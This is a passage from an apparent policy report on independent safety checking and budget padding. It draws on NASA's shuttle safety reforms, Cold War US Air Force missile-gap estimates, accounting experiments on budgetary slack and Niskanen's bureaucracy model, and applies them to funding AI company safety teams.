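The Board took this design from organisations it thought managed comparable dangers well. Two were the US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear propulsion programmes, which keep technical and funding authority over safety separate from programme management. The Navy had run its reactors for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident.

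Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that verifies launches for the US Air Force and faces no schedule or cost pressure. The Board reported that 2.9 per cent of Air Force launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial ones, and credited the corporation's checks with greatly reducing engineering errors. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and experience, so independent checking might explain only part of the difference in failure rates.

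### What the assessor loses by distance

A separately funded assessor may know less about a programme and have less influence over it. NASA argued something similar when it rejected central funding in 1990. It told GAO that project managers might feel less responsible for safety if another office paid for it, that they and the safety staff would interact less, and that headquarters would need many more staff to run the system. It also thought it was healthy for safety staff to have to defend their requests to project managers. Safety managers at the Goddard Space Flight Center largely agreed and said they had never had trouble getting funds, although, according to Johnson's safety director, every other centre wanted central funding.

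GAO replied that project managers should keep their responsibility for safety and most of the money for it. NASA planned to spend over $500 million a year on safety and quality, mostly through the contractors that built the hardware. GAO said only the $124 million for the field centres' safety organisations needed to move, and doubted that administering it would take many people. It agreed that the safety staff and the projects should keep working together, but wanted trade-offs between them decided at the top of the agency rather than in a project office.

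There is some evidence that safety reviewers can be less effective when they are distant from the technical work or from the managers. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress created an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. It reviewed the shuttle from 1971 onwards, but the Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the details of the booster joint that destroyed Challenger. The Debris Assessment Team had the expertise that such a panel might lack, but it had little direct connection to the managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this the main reason communication about the foam was so poor.

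A safety group can be independent and still know the work closely. Feynman praised the shuttle's software checks, in which a separate group took an adversarial attitude to the programmers and tested the code as a customer would. The group treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and it had found only about six. The Aerospace Corporation had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and it followed each rocket from design through post-flight analysis. Both arrangements are expensive, and NASA managers had suggested cutting the elaborate software tests because they thought they were no longer necessary.

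NASA's safety staff had learned little from depending on the programme. The Board said they had to either rubber-stamp the programme's analyses or argue against people who almost always had more information. AI companies considering an internal audit function must also decide how to pay for expertise, but moving the budget to headquarters would not by itself give an assessor the skill to repeat a test.

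Separate funding could also encourage requests for more than is needed. An authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule has little reason to stop asking for tests, and the Board's recommendation put no cap on its budget. GAO's proposal to settle trade-offs at the top of the agency would limit this somewhat, as long as senior managers could tell which tests were necessary.

### What NASA did next

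The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that the changes it recommended would be "internally resisted". In its official response, NASA accepted the findings and promised to comply with the recommendations. It created independent engineering capacity and returned the shuttle to flight in July 2005. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight, according to BTW Media. On that flight, Discovery lost a large piece of foam from a different part of its tank than Columbia had, and NASA paused flights again.

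This is a weak test of the technical authority, because no reorganisation alone could have fixed the physical problem that made the foam come off, and the score of 12 out of 15 does not measure how independent the new engineers were. According to a critical review published by SpaceRef, NASA may have made a mistake by endorsing the recommendations before studying what they would involve, and it taught everyone that nothing was mandatory when it turned mandatory achievements into "goals" as the work became difficult.

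Early reviews after Challenger were more favourable. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote that the new headquarters safety office had come a long way towards being "essentially independent", though it would need management's support. GAO's *Space Shuttle Accident* concluded that NASA had addressed, or was addressing, the intent of all 39 recommendations in the Rogers Commission's report. GAO later found that shuttle managers encouraged staff to speak up about safety. But in 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the head of the safety office had never been given the direct authority the Rogers Commission had called for, and that the shuttle programme still paid most of the people who checked its work.

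## US Air Force estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, 1955 to 1961

In the 1950s, the US Air Force estimated how many long-range bombers and missiles the Soviet Union was building, and it also asked Congress for the American bombers and missiles to match them. This gave it a reason to want high estimates of danger, unlike NASA's managers, who had a reason to want low ones because they had flights to launch.

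Government directives made the armed services responsible for military intelligence and limited the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to economic and scientific questions, as Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the period. The agencies published joint forecasts called National Intelligence Estimates. But the office in charge of them depended almost entirely on the Air Force for analysis of Soviet bombers and missiles, according to a 1983 account by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint.

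A high estimate supported a large request in two ways. More Soviet missiles meant more targets for American weapons, and those missiles could also destroy more American weapons before use, so the Air Force would need spares. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence officers were under constant pressure to fit their estimates to the service's budget wishes. The pressure came from superiors, as it did at NASA, but here it pushed the estimates up.

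### The bomber gap

At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, new jet bombers that seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the episode, concludes that the attachés had apparently seen the same 10 aircraft fly past in different formations, but Kaplan says that nobody has confirmed this.

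The air show seemed to confirm calculations the Air Force was already making. Its analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs. They assumed the factory ran two shifts, that output would rise as workers gained experience, and that the Soviets would build a second factory. From this they calculated that the Soviets would have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. The joint estimate of 1956 used that figure, and at one point the Air Force predicted 600 to 800 Bisons. The analysts also believed the Soviets wanted to be able to strike a long list of American targets, which by US calculations would take about 500 bombers.

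The CIA's economists were allowed to estimate Soviet military spending, and they used that permission to get data on the Bison bombers. They noticed that the tail numbers in photographs ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory seemed to be building the planes in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, which made its production estimate about double what it should have been. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small and that batches of ten fitted everything else it knew about the factory and Soviet intentions.

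The economists were right. According to the CIA history, the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of another heavy bomber, the Bear, in service.

### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

The two sides were still deadlocked when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) weeks earlier. The intelligence agencies dropped the large bomber forecast and instead predicted that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan says there was no solid evidence for this and that the Air Force had simply replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs".

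There is an innocent explanation for keeping the estimate of 500 missiles after the evidence for it was gone, though doing so looks suspicious. The figure came from the list of American targets, and anyone who believed the Soviets wanted to hit those targets would expect them to need about as many missiles. The CIA's analysts, who had just won a dispute with the Air Force over Bison bombers, also accepted the new forecast.

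By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, which seemed too few for such a large programme. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing many tests. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile and stood to gain from a large Soviet programme. A joint committee under an Air Force colonel found nothing to support his claim and thought his sources might have been counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

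### The forecasts side by side

In 1960 the US intelligence community's joint estimates began to record large disagreements about how many missiles the Soviets would have on launchers. The table compares forecasts from three of these estimates: *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960) and *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961). The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from a later set of *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The actual numbers, which analysts established later in the 1960s, come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA.

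| Forecast for | Made in | Air Force | CIA or joint figure | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | February 1960 | 185 | 140–200 | about 140 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | August 1960 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | June 1961 | at least 120 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
| Mid-1963 | February 1960 | 640 | 350–450 | no separate figure | 91 |
| Mid-1963 | August 1960 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 91 |
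| Mid-1963 | June 1961 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 rose by 9 per cent between the first two estimates and then fell by 21 per cent, but the other agencies cut their figures much faster. In August 1960 the Air Force's forecast was 1.75 times the CIA's. By June 1961 it was about 2.4 times the midpoint of the joint range.

The Air Force was also more willing to forecast distant years. In August 1960 the other agencies declined to project beyond 1963, while the Air Force argued that, without evidence to the contrary, the same rate of growth should continue through 1965. Because its forecasts reached further ahead, its highest figure rose from 880 launchers (for mid-1964) in the February 1960 estimate to 1,450 (for mid-1966) in June 1961. Anyone comparing only those two figures would have seen a fast-growing threat, even though the Air Force had lowered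 its forecast for mid-1964 from 880 to 850. Successive requests from a safety team need to be compared with the same care, because a rising total may simply cover a longer period.

### How much the budget explains

From August 1960, the agencies' forecasts matched their interests. The Air Force, which wanted missiles, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Bird and Bird find it unsurprising that the "most egregious exaggerations" came from the service likely to benefit. Parkinson and Potter say the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

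The Air Force was also selective about remedies. Once it accepted that a surprise attack could destroy its bombers on the ground, it agreed to spread them over more bases and keep some in the air, which strengthened its case for more and newer aircraft. It resisted putting them in hardened shelters, saying that these would cost too much and might not protect the bombers from radiation. In Kaplan's view, the real reason was that shelters might have led to cuts in the dispersal and airborne programmes.

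But the Air Force's budget motive cannot explain why the other forecasts were also so high. In February 1960 the Army and Navy, which would have gained from a small Soviet force, still expected about 140 launchers by mid-1961, or 35 times the actual number. The CIA had no missile force of its own to fund, yet its August 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was too high by 309 launchers, compared with 609 for the Air Force. About half of the Air Force's error for mid-1963, and about three quarters of its error for mid-1961, therefore also appeared in forecasts by organizations without its budget motive.

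Much of the shared error came from a reasonable inference about the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM. The Soviets kept testing it, so analysts expected them to deploy it widely, not knowing that Soviet leaders had decided to limit deployment. The SS-6 was a good space rocket, but it was a poor weapon because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed enormous support facilities. Analysts also disagreed about production. The low end of the February 1960 range was based on one factory's output and the high end on two.

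Worst-case reasoning is another possible explanation. If the Air Force guessed too low, it might lose its bombers in a surprise attack, whereas guessing too high would waste money. Many people outside the Air Force also assumed that Soviet aims were mainly offensive, and the CIA's *Watching the Bear* counts this assumption as a reason for a blind spot in US intelligence. In its dissents, the Air Force argued that the Soviets would not settle for deterring an attack and wanted "decisive military superiority".

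In August 1960, the Air Force called the programme that led to 700 launchers "the most likely Soviet program". It could have justified preparing for 700 launchers as a precaution against an unlikely but terrible possibility, but it presented the programme as a prediction. If the figure included a safety margin, readers could not tell how large it was.

The Air Force may have believed its numbers, so none of this proves that it inflated them on purpose. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and missiles, gave briefings on Soviet missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. He had trained in a group that first imagined horrifying things the Soviets might be doing and then looked for the evidence. Kaplan thinks Keegan believed in this method.

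The Army and Navy had an interest in low figures, so their greater accuracy does not show that they were more honest. Kaplan writes that very few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy forecasts seriously, partly because the budget motive was so obvious. The Navy also had a poor record, since its head of intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. People therefore dismissed the most accurate forecasts, although it is generally sensible to discount an interested party's claims.

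The CIA had some stake in the dispute too. Its analysts were eager to work on strategic weapons, and challenging the Air Force was the best way to get that work.

### What recorded dissent achieved

In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, had to defend a lower forecast at a hostile Senate hearing. Senator Lyndon Johnson said the committees wanted to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles answered that it was mainly because of new evidence. He left angry and ordered a review of everything the agencies knew about Soviet missile sites.

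Roland Inlow ran the CIA branch that studied missile production and deployment. He reported that the equivalent of only 10 to 12 analysts were working on deployment, but he didn't use the hearing to argue for a bigger branch. He said that doubling or tripling the resources probably wouldn't speed up progress much in the next year or two. Dulles approved a task force of about 30 analysts anyway and made Inlow its deputy head.

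The review forced the Air Force to show its evidence. The Air Force had briefed the heads of the other agencies from a closely guarded list of suspected launch sites, but had not given the supporting data to the joint committee on missiles. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, demanded a written version. A working group under an Army officer then assessed about 95 locations. It confirmed only the known test range at Tyuratam. It classed none of the others as probable, four as possible, twelve as undetermined, and the rest as doubtful or negative.

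The August 1960 estimate set out three possible Soviet programmes and recorded which one each agency thought most likely. Readers could see that only the Air Force chose the highest, and that it did so because it disagreed with the others about Soviet intentions. The Army also explained its view, arguing that the US intelligence community overestimated the Soviet force because it gave too little weight to years of searching that had found no launch sites.

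Some people who used the Air Force's estimates did not see other agencies' dissents. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the Air Force sponsored, received estimates only from the Air Force. They tested their conclusions about a surprise attack using 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, figures they considered low. Kaplan writes that they had no way of knowing that some agencies predicted only 50. Symington and most other Democratic senators also heard only the Air Force's version.

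President Eisenhower, who had better information, asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster found that the old estimates had assumed a second Bison factory and production rates that turned out to be wrong. Eisenhower then felt more secure in resisting claims of a missile gap. An executive could review a safety team's old forecasts in the same way, although a team that has made only a few will have little record to review.

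Recorded dissent did not settle the question. Parkinson and Potter judge that the August 1960 estimate "increased rather than reduced uncertainty". The Air Force could always reply that the missing launchers were in places nobody had searched. By then, the Soviets had just ended the aerial search by shooting down an American U-2 spy plane.

### How satellites settled the count

A CIA satellite programme called CORONA returned its first usable film in August 1960. That mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Analysts still took another year to reach an answer, because showing that launchers were absent required pictures of every region where the Soviets might have put them.

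In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, called the missile gap a hoax. The joint estimate that June greatly reduced the estimated number of Soviet launchers, but the Air Force still put it at 120 or more. By September a panel of outside scientists, executives and military officers had reviewed the new photographs and concluded that the Soviets had at most 25 operational launch pads. Later that month the US intelligence community's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers.

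The Air Force still dissented, expecting the Soviets to deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap and its successors much faster than most of the other agencies predicted. The photographs had settled how many launchers existed in 1961, but the agencies still had to forecast the number for 1965.

Soviet launchers were unusually easy to measure because they were large, did not move, and needed railways and construction work that a satellite could photograph without Soviet cooperation. Most of what an AI safety team estimates is not visible in this way. Evaluators can repeat a test of what a model does today, but they cannot observe what it would do in a situation nobody has tried.

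### Team B

In the 1960s the forecasts began to be too low. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they did not account for the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments, so there was a reasonable case for a second opinion. In 1976 a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, made its own assessment of the intelligence on Soviet strategic forces.

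Team B reached more alarming conclusions than the CIA. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Team B's report emphasized the claim that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike. Team B's conclusions resembled the Air Force's dissent of 1960, but they came from outside the agencies and had more success, influencing later official estimates of Soviet intentions.

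The claim has not held up well. Podvig argues that the outcome of a Soviet first strike would have been highly uncertain and that the United States had a formidable force to deter one. He writes that even a theoretical ability to launch such an attack probably could not have brought the Soviets tangible political gains. His verdict came three decades later, whereas satellites had shown within about a year that the missile gap did not exist. The delay was partly because intentions are much harder to check than the number of launchers.

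Podvig adds that the first-strike view already had influential supporters in American politics, many associated with groups such as the Committee on the Present Danger. An outside expert may already have a strong opinion about the threat, even with nothing to gain from a larger missile budget. Whoever appoints a panel can therefore influence its conclusions by choosing its members, and the same risk applies to the independent assessors of Anthropic's risk reports.

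## Experiments in which the person who knows the cost asks for the budget

Nobody can say how much of the Air Force's forecast was padding, because nobody knows what its analysts privately believed. Accounting researchers avoid this problem in the laboratory by telling participants the true cost of a project and then letting them ask someone else for the money. Anything they request above the true cost is padding, which the researchers call "budgetary slack" and can measure exactly.

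### The standard design

The usual design follows the model in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985). A subordinate and a superior both know what a project will earn and how likely each possible cost is, but only the subordinate learns the actual cost, and he then requests a budget. If the superior funds the project, the subordinate keeps the difference between the budget and the actual cost, and the superior keeps whatever the project earns above the budget.

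Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, ran such an experiment with university students. Each project earned 200 experimental dollars, and its cost was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 200. The student who requested the budget knew the cost, but his superior never learned it. If the cost was 80, a student who asked for 80 kept nothing and left his superior 120, while one who asked for 150 kept 70 and left her 50. If she refused the request, neither earned anything from the project, although he still received a fixed salary of 100. The students played 20 anonymous rounds over a computer network, with a randomly chosen partner each time.

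If people care only about money, the subordinate should ask for nearly 200 whatever the project costs. The superior should accept, because a tiny profit is better than none.

### How much people pad

People ask for much less than that. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) reports the best-known early experiment. Its participants gave up money to report costs honestly or partly honestly, and they did not lie more when lying paid better. The earliest study that Douthit and Stevens cite for this kind of honesty is Young (1985), in which participants set their own budgets without needing anyone's approval.

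Douthit and Stevens measured padding as a share of the most a student could have added. If the cost was 80, a student could add up to 120, so a request for 140 contained 50 per cent of the possible padding. They varied whether students stated the project's cost as a fact or proposed how much of the profit the superior would get. The payoffs were the same either way, but students could lie only when stating a cost. They also varied whether students knew how much money the superior had started with, which would let them compare her income with their own.

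| | Student stated a cost | Student proposed a split |
|---|---|---|
| Superior's pay hidden | 41% padding, 29% of requests refused | 61% padding, 32% refused |
| Superior's pay known | 49% padding, 22% refused | 56% padding, 34% refused |

Requiring students to state a cost reduced padding by 20 percentage points when the superior's pay was hidden, but by only 7 points when it was known, and the statistical evidence for the smaller reduction was weak. Douthit and Stevens attribute the difference to fairness. An honest request gives the whole profit to the superior, so a student who wants an equal split has to lie. Students who could compare incomes had a stronger preference for equal payoffs.

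This is a small reason to make safety teams request resources in factual terms. Teams may pad their requests less when they state on a form how many chip-hours a test takes than when they discuss in a meeting how much of the budget they would like.

Ranking people can also change what they report, even when the ranking has no effect on anyone's pay. In *The Effect of Rankings on Honesty in Budget Reporting*, Sooy, Brown and colleagues (2014) found that participants ranked by the firm's profit reported more honestly than those ranked at random, while those ranked by their own pay reported less honestly.

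### What a cap costs and saves

Antle and Eppen modeled a funder whose requesters pad their budgets as much as they can. The funder's best policy is to turn down some projects that are worth more than they cost, because this limits padding on the rest.

Suppose a project is worth 100 to the funder and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The average cost is 50, so a funder who knew every cost and paid exactly that would gain 50 on average. If she grants every request and requesters always ask for 100, she gains nothing and the requesters keep 50 on average.

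If she announces that she will never pay more than 50, the requester asks for 50 whenever a project costs less than that, and the project goes ahead. This happens half the time and leaves her 50, so her average gain is 25. The funded projects cost 25 on average, so the requester keeps an average of 25 on each, or 12.5 across all projects. The other half, which do not go ahead, would have cost 75 and gained 25 on average, so the loss across all projects is 12.5.

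With a cap of k, the funder pays for k per cent of the projects and gains 100 − k on each:

average gain = (k / 100) × (100 − k)

This is highest when k is 50.

| Cap | Funder gains | Requester keeps | Lost on refused projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The funder has to keep to the cap even when this costs her money. If a requester says his project costs 70 and she believes him, she would gain 30 by making an exception. But once she makes exceptions, requesters with cheap projects will also say 70.

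A cap is less valuable if people pad only as much as the students did. When requesters add half of the possible padding, a funder who grants every request gains 25, as much as the best cap gains her when people pad fully, and she loses no projects. A cap still helps her a little, but it should be higher. If requesters add half the difference between the true cost and the cap, a cap of 50 gains her about 31, and the best cap, about 67, gains her 33.

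Padding may also do some good, because a manager who expects to keep some of the money may search harder for good projects. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) extended the model to include this benefit.

The funder in this example knows that the project is worth 100, but a safety team's management often has to infer a project's value from the team's own risk estimate. In the example, the best cap is half the project's value, up to the maximum cost of 100. If a team persuades management that work worth 100 is worth 200, the best cap appears to be 100 instead of 50. The team can then ask for 100 every time, and management's real gain falls back to zero. So a cap protects management against an overstated cost, but not against an overstated risk that management used to set the cap.

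The calculation also counts only the funder and the requester. Suppose a safety project is worth 100 to the company and another 100 to the public. The company's best cap is still 50, but the average loss from refused projects rises from 12.5 to 62.5 when the public's share is included.

### What happens when the superior can refuse

The superiors in Douthit and Stevens's first experiment refused between 22 and 34 per cent of requests, even though each refusal cost them money. In theory, a superior who has not committed herself to a cap gains nothing from the right to refuse, because she will accept any request that leaves her a profit. The second experiment suggests that some of the refusals were punishment, since superiors were more likely to refuse a request that stated a cost than one that proposed a split when both left them the same profit.

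The projects in the experiment were worth 200, so halving the results puts them on the same scale as the cap example. The losses in the last column are the possible gain minus what the two sides earned.

| | Funder gains | Requester keeps | Lost on refused projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 50, full padding (theory) | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Cost stated, superior's pay hidden | 24.6 | 16.2 | 9.1 |
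| Cost stated, superior's pay known | 22.4 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Split proposed, superior's pay known | 17.5 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Split proposed, superior's pay hidden | 15.2 | 24.4 | 10.2 |

In the best case, a superior who announced no cap did about as well as she could have done with the ideal cap against people who always pad their requests as much as they can. This result came from both the students' honesty and her willingness to refuse requests.

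When superiors in the second experiment could set the salary, they paid about 30 of a possible 100. Students with higher salaries padded their requests less, but each extra dollar of salary reduced the padding in an average request by only about 40 cents, so raising salaries cost more than it saved.

The right to refuse may also make people feel less obliged to be honest. *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals* (Rankin, Schwartz and Young, 2008) compared requests that stated a cost with requests that proposed a split. Having to state a cost reduced padding when the subordinate had the final say, but made no detectable difference when the superior could refuse. Questionnaire answers suggested that subordinates saw the request as part of a negotiation when the superior could refuse, and as an ethical choice when they had the final say themselves.

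Douthit and Stevens used nearly the same instructions and still found an effect of honesty when the superior could refuse. One change was that the subordinate's salary came out of the superior's funds, whereas in the earlier study the experimenter paid it. They think this is closer to a real firm, where money is limited. On their evidence, the right to refuse can weaken honesty but usually does not remove it.

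### A limit that the requester cannot see

A limit on budget requests can make them more honest and still leave the funder worse off. *The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting* (Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill, 2026) describes two experiments run in 2020, each with an owner, a manager and an employee. The employee's project earned 4,000 units of an experimental currency and cost between 2,000 and 4,000. In some groups, the manager set a limit, and any request above it failed automatically. In the others, the owner paid whatever the employee asked for. The first experiment had 147 students in a campus laboratory, and the second had 168 students at home.

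| | Employee's padding | Owner's average gain from the employee's project |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, no limit | 49% | 520 |
| Laboratory, limit | 35% | 370 |
| Home, no limit | 51% | 506 |
| Home, limit | 28% | 400 |

Employees padded their requests less when there was a limit, but the owner lost more from failed requests than she gained from the reduced padding. If every request in the laboratory group with a limit had succeeded, she would have gained roughly 650 per project.

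The timing probably explains part of the loss, because the employee made his request before the manager chose the limit and so could not trim it to fit. If the limit is announced first, an employee whose project costs 2,300 can request exactly the limit and go ahead. When he has to guess a hidden limit, he may request too much and lose a project that both sides wanted.

Some of the limits were also too strict. Managers learned whether the cost was in the lower or upper half of the range before setting a limit. For the lower half, they set it at about 2,700 on average, although projects there could cost up to 2,950. A limit of 2,950 would have let every one of those projects go ahead and left the owner at least 1,050 on each. When requesters pad fully, a lower limit leaves the owner with less overall, because the savings on each project do not make up for the projects lost.

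A company that wants to cap safety requests would therefore do better to announce the cap and check it against the work's likely cost. An executive who turns down requests without saying what she would have accepted is imposing something like the hidden limit. The anonymous accounts of OpenAI's flex requests describe repeated refusals and mention no published cap.

The managers in these experiments also requested money for their own projects, which the owner always granted. A head of safety is in a similar position when she screens her teams' requests and then takes her own to the chief executive. Screening might make her more honest, because she has to consider the owner's interests, or less honest, because she feels she has already done her share. In the laboratory, the managers' honesty fell from 47 to 37 per cent when they set limits, but that difference could easily be chance. At home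 it rose from 38 to 51 per cent, and the evidence for that rise is only slightly stronger. It is therefore still unclear how screening affects the screener's own requests.

### Monitoring and comparison with colleagues

A superior can also learn something about the true cost. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, found that managers reported more honestly when the owner had some information about their honesty than when she had none. But precise information improved honesty less than rough information did.

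They explain this as a trade-off between money and appearing honest. Suppose the true cost is 42 and the owner knows only that it is below 50. A manager who asks for 50 keeps 8 and still looks honest. If the owner knows the cost is between 40 and 45, the manager can keep only 3 and still look honest. He may then decide that looking honest is no longer worth the money he gives up, and ask for far more.

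Later studies have challenged this result. Abdel-Rahim and Stevens (2018) re-examined it in *Information system precision and honesty in managerial reporting*, and Douthit, Majerczyk and McLuckie Thain (2024) revised the theory in *Updated Theory and New Evidence on the Effect of Information System Precision* to account for later evidence on non-financial motives. Abdel-Rahim and Stevens found that information can make reports more honest, so the benefit of having some information seems better supported than the harm of having too much. For an AI company, this is a modest argument for letting an outsider repeat a few of a safety team's tests, even if repeating all of them is impossible.

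*Honesty Is the Best Policy* describes an experiment in which more effective audits had no significant effect on how truthfully people reported. People reported less truthfully when more of their income depended on results. Honest colleagues made people more truthful, but this effect was weaker when the pay incentives were strong.

People can also become less honest when they learn how their colleagues behave. In *How does Peer Honesty Affect Focal Manager Honesty*, Paz, Reichert and Woods (2014) showed managers all the other managers' reports, and honesty fell. The managers used other people's dishonesty to justify their own, even when they knew that only some of the others were dishonest. If a company circulates every team's compute requests to discourage padding, its more honest teams might see how much the others pad and start doing the same.

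Circulating results along with the requests may work better. *Using Budgets for Performance Evaluation* reports an experiment in which people padded their budgets less when co-workers could see both their budgets and their performance, at least when superiors did not use the budgets to allocate resources. When superiors used the same budget both to allocate resources and to judge performance, padding disappeared, presumably because a budget that wins more resources also sets a harder target. A safety team that gets twelve specialists by promising thirty evaluations would have to deliver all thirty. Judging a team against its budget suits countable work, but a team judged on the number of its evaluations might choose easy ones.

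### What happens over repeated rounds

Padding in Douthit and Stevens's experiment rose at the start and then settled. Students padded less in the first five rounds than in the last fifteen, mostly because they padded little in the first two. This pattern did not differ significantly with the wording of the request or the visibility of the superior's pay. The students seem to have needed a couple of rounds to work out how the game's rewards worked or to get comfortable asking for more.

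This is weak evidence about inflation over successive reviews, because the experimenters deliberately removed most of what might cause it. Each student got a random partner each round, so he could not learn how a particular superior cut requests and pad his own to compensate. Each round also had a new project with a new cost, so he had no previous allocation to build on. Abdel-Rahim and colleagues also re-paired their participants at random in each of ten rounds, and they averaged their measure of honesty over all ten.

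A lasting relationship between a requester and a superior could increase or reduce padding. Young and later experimenters found that social pressure and reputation affect padding, and a requester who has to face the same superior next year may pad less for fear of being caught. But the requester also has time to learn how the superior cuts requests, and may pad more to compensate. These experiments do show that people can make the same kind of request many times without asking for ever more. Finding out whether the relationship itself produces inflation requires following the same requester and reviewer over many years, as is possible with government budgets.

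### How a safety team differs from the participants

The participants were mostly students, and the stakes were small. Douthit and Stevens's students earned about $20 in their first experiment, on top of $10 for showing up. A student who padded the budget fully could earn about $20 more in an average round, but the experimenters paid for only one of the 20 rounds, chosen at random, so each decision to lie was worth about a dollar. Evans and colleagues found that people did not lie more when lying paid better, so larger sums might change less than one would expect, but experimenters cannot offer participants anything like a department's annual budget.

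The participants also padded for their own gain, whereas a safety team may pad for a cause. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) came closest to testing this difference. They found that managers reported less honestly when other employees shared the benefit of the padding, apparently because sharing made it easier to justify. Managers padded less, however, if they knew that those employees preferred honesty. Believing that the money will prevent a disaster could make padding much easier to justify than sharing it with colleagues does. But the experiment didn't test that motive, and people who care about safety may also care more than most about accurate reports.

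In the *Great Effort, Some Concern* experiment, people who had worked to get their information, as a safety team has to, used it more selfishly than people who had simply received it. The effect was weaker when the setting reminded them of honesty.

Unlike a safety team's reviewer, the experimenters did not have to distinguish padding from an honest mistake or a margin for error, because the students knew the true cost exactly.

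Finally, these experiments could not show whether people would ask for too little, because neither Douthit and Stevens nor Abdel-Rahim and colleagues let participants request less than the true cost. Students also risked little if their request was refused. They kept their salary and met a randomly chosen superior in the next round, while a safety team that annoys its executives has to go back to the same people.

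## Government agencies' requests over successive budget years

Government agencies ask the same reviewers for money year after year, and many leave a record of what they requested and received. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these records can show some of the effects of a long relationship on requests, although nobody knows an agency's true need.

A US federal agency first submits its budget request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president. OMB reviews and often changes the request, and the president then sends a budget to Congress. Many states have a similar process, with a governor in the president's place.

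### Niskanen's budget-maximising official

In 1971 the American economist William Niskanen published the best-known theory of why agencies ask for too much. He assumed that an official wants the largest budget he can get, because his salary, power and reputation tend to rise with it. In Niskanen's model, the agency is the only supplier of its service and knows what the service costs, while the legislature does not. The agency offers a complete programme for a total budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject. The official's one constraint is that he must deliver what he promised, so the budget has to cover the cost.

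Suppose an agency's inspections cost 60 each. The first is worth 99.5 to the legislature, and each further inspection is worth 1 less than the one before. The legislature would ideally buy 40, because the 40th is worth 60.5 and the 41st only 59.5. But it would accept a larger programme rather than have none, as long as the total value is at least the total price.

| | Inspections | Total value | Lowest possible cost | Budget |
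|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the legislature | 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Official wants the largest budget | 80 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Official wants the most slack | 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 3,200 |

Niskanen's official offers 80 inspections for 4,800. The last 40 cost 2,400 but are worth only 1,600, and that loss of 800 cancels the legislature's entire gain from the first 40. Niskanen predicted oversupply in general. With straight-line values and costs like these, the agency does exactly twice as much work as it should.

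An agency official can request too many inspections without overstating the cost of any of them or wasting money in carrying them out. An auditor who checked the price of each inspection would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a safety team could price every evaluation honestly and still propose far more than are worth running.

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger replied in 1974 that officials also want slack, meaning money beyond the lowest cost of the work, which they can spend as they like. An official who cared only about slack would offer the ideal 40 inspections, charge 3,200 and keep 800 for extra staff or favourite projects. The laboratory experiments measured something close to this. Niskanen later accepted that slack describes what officials want better than the total budget does.

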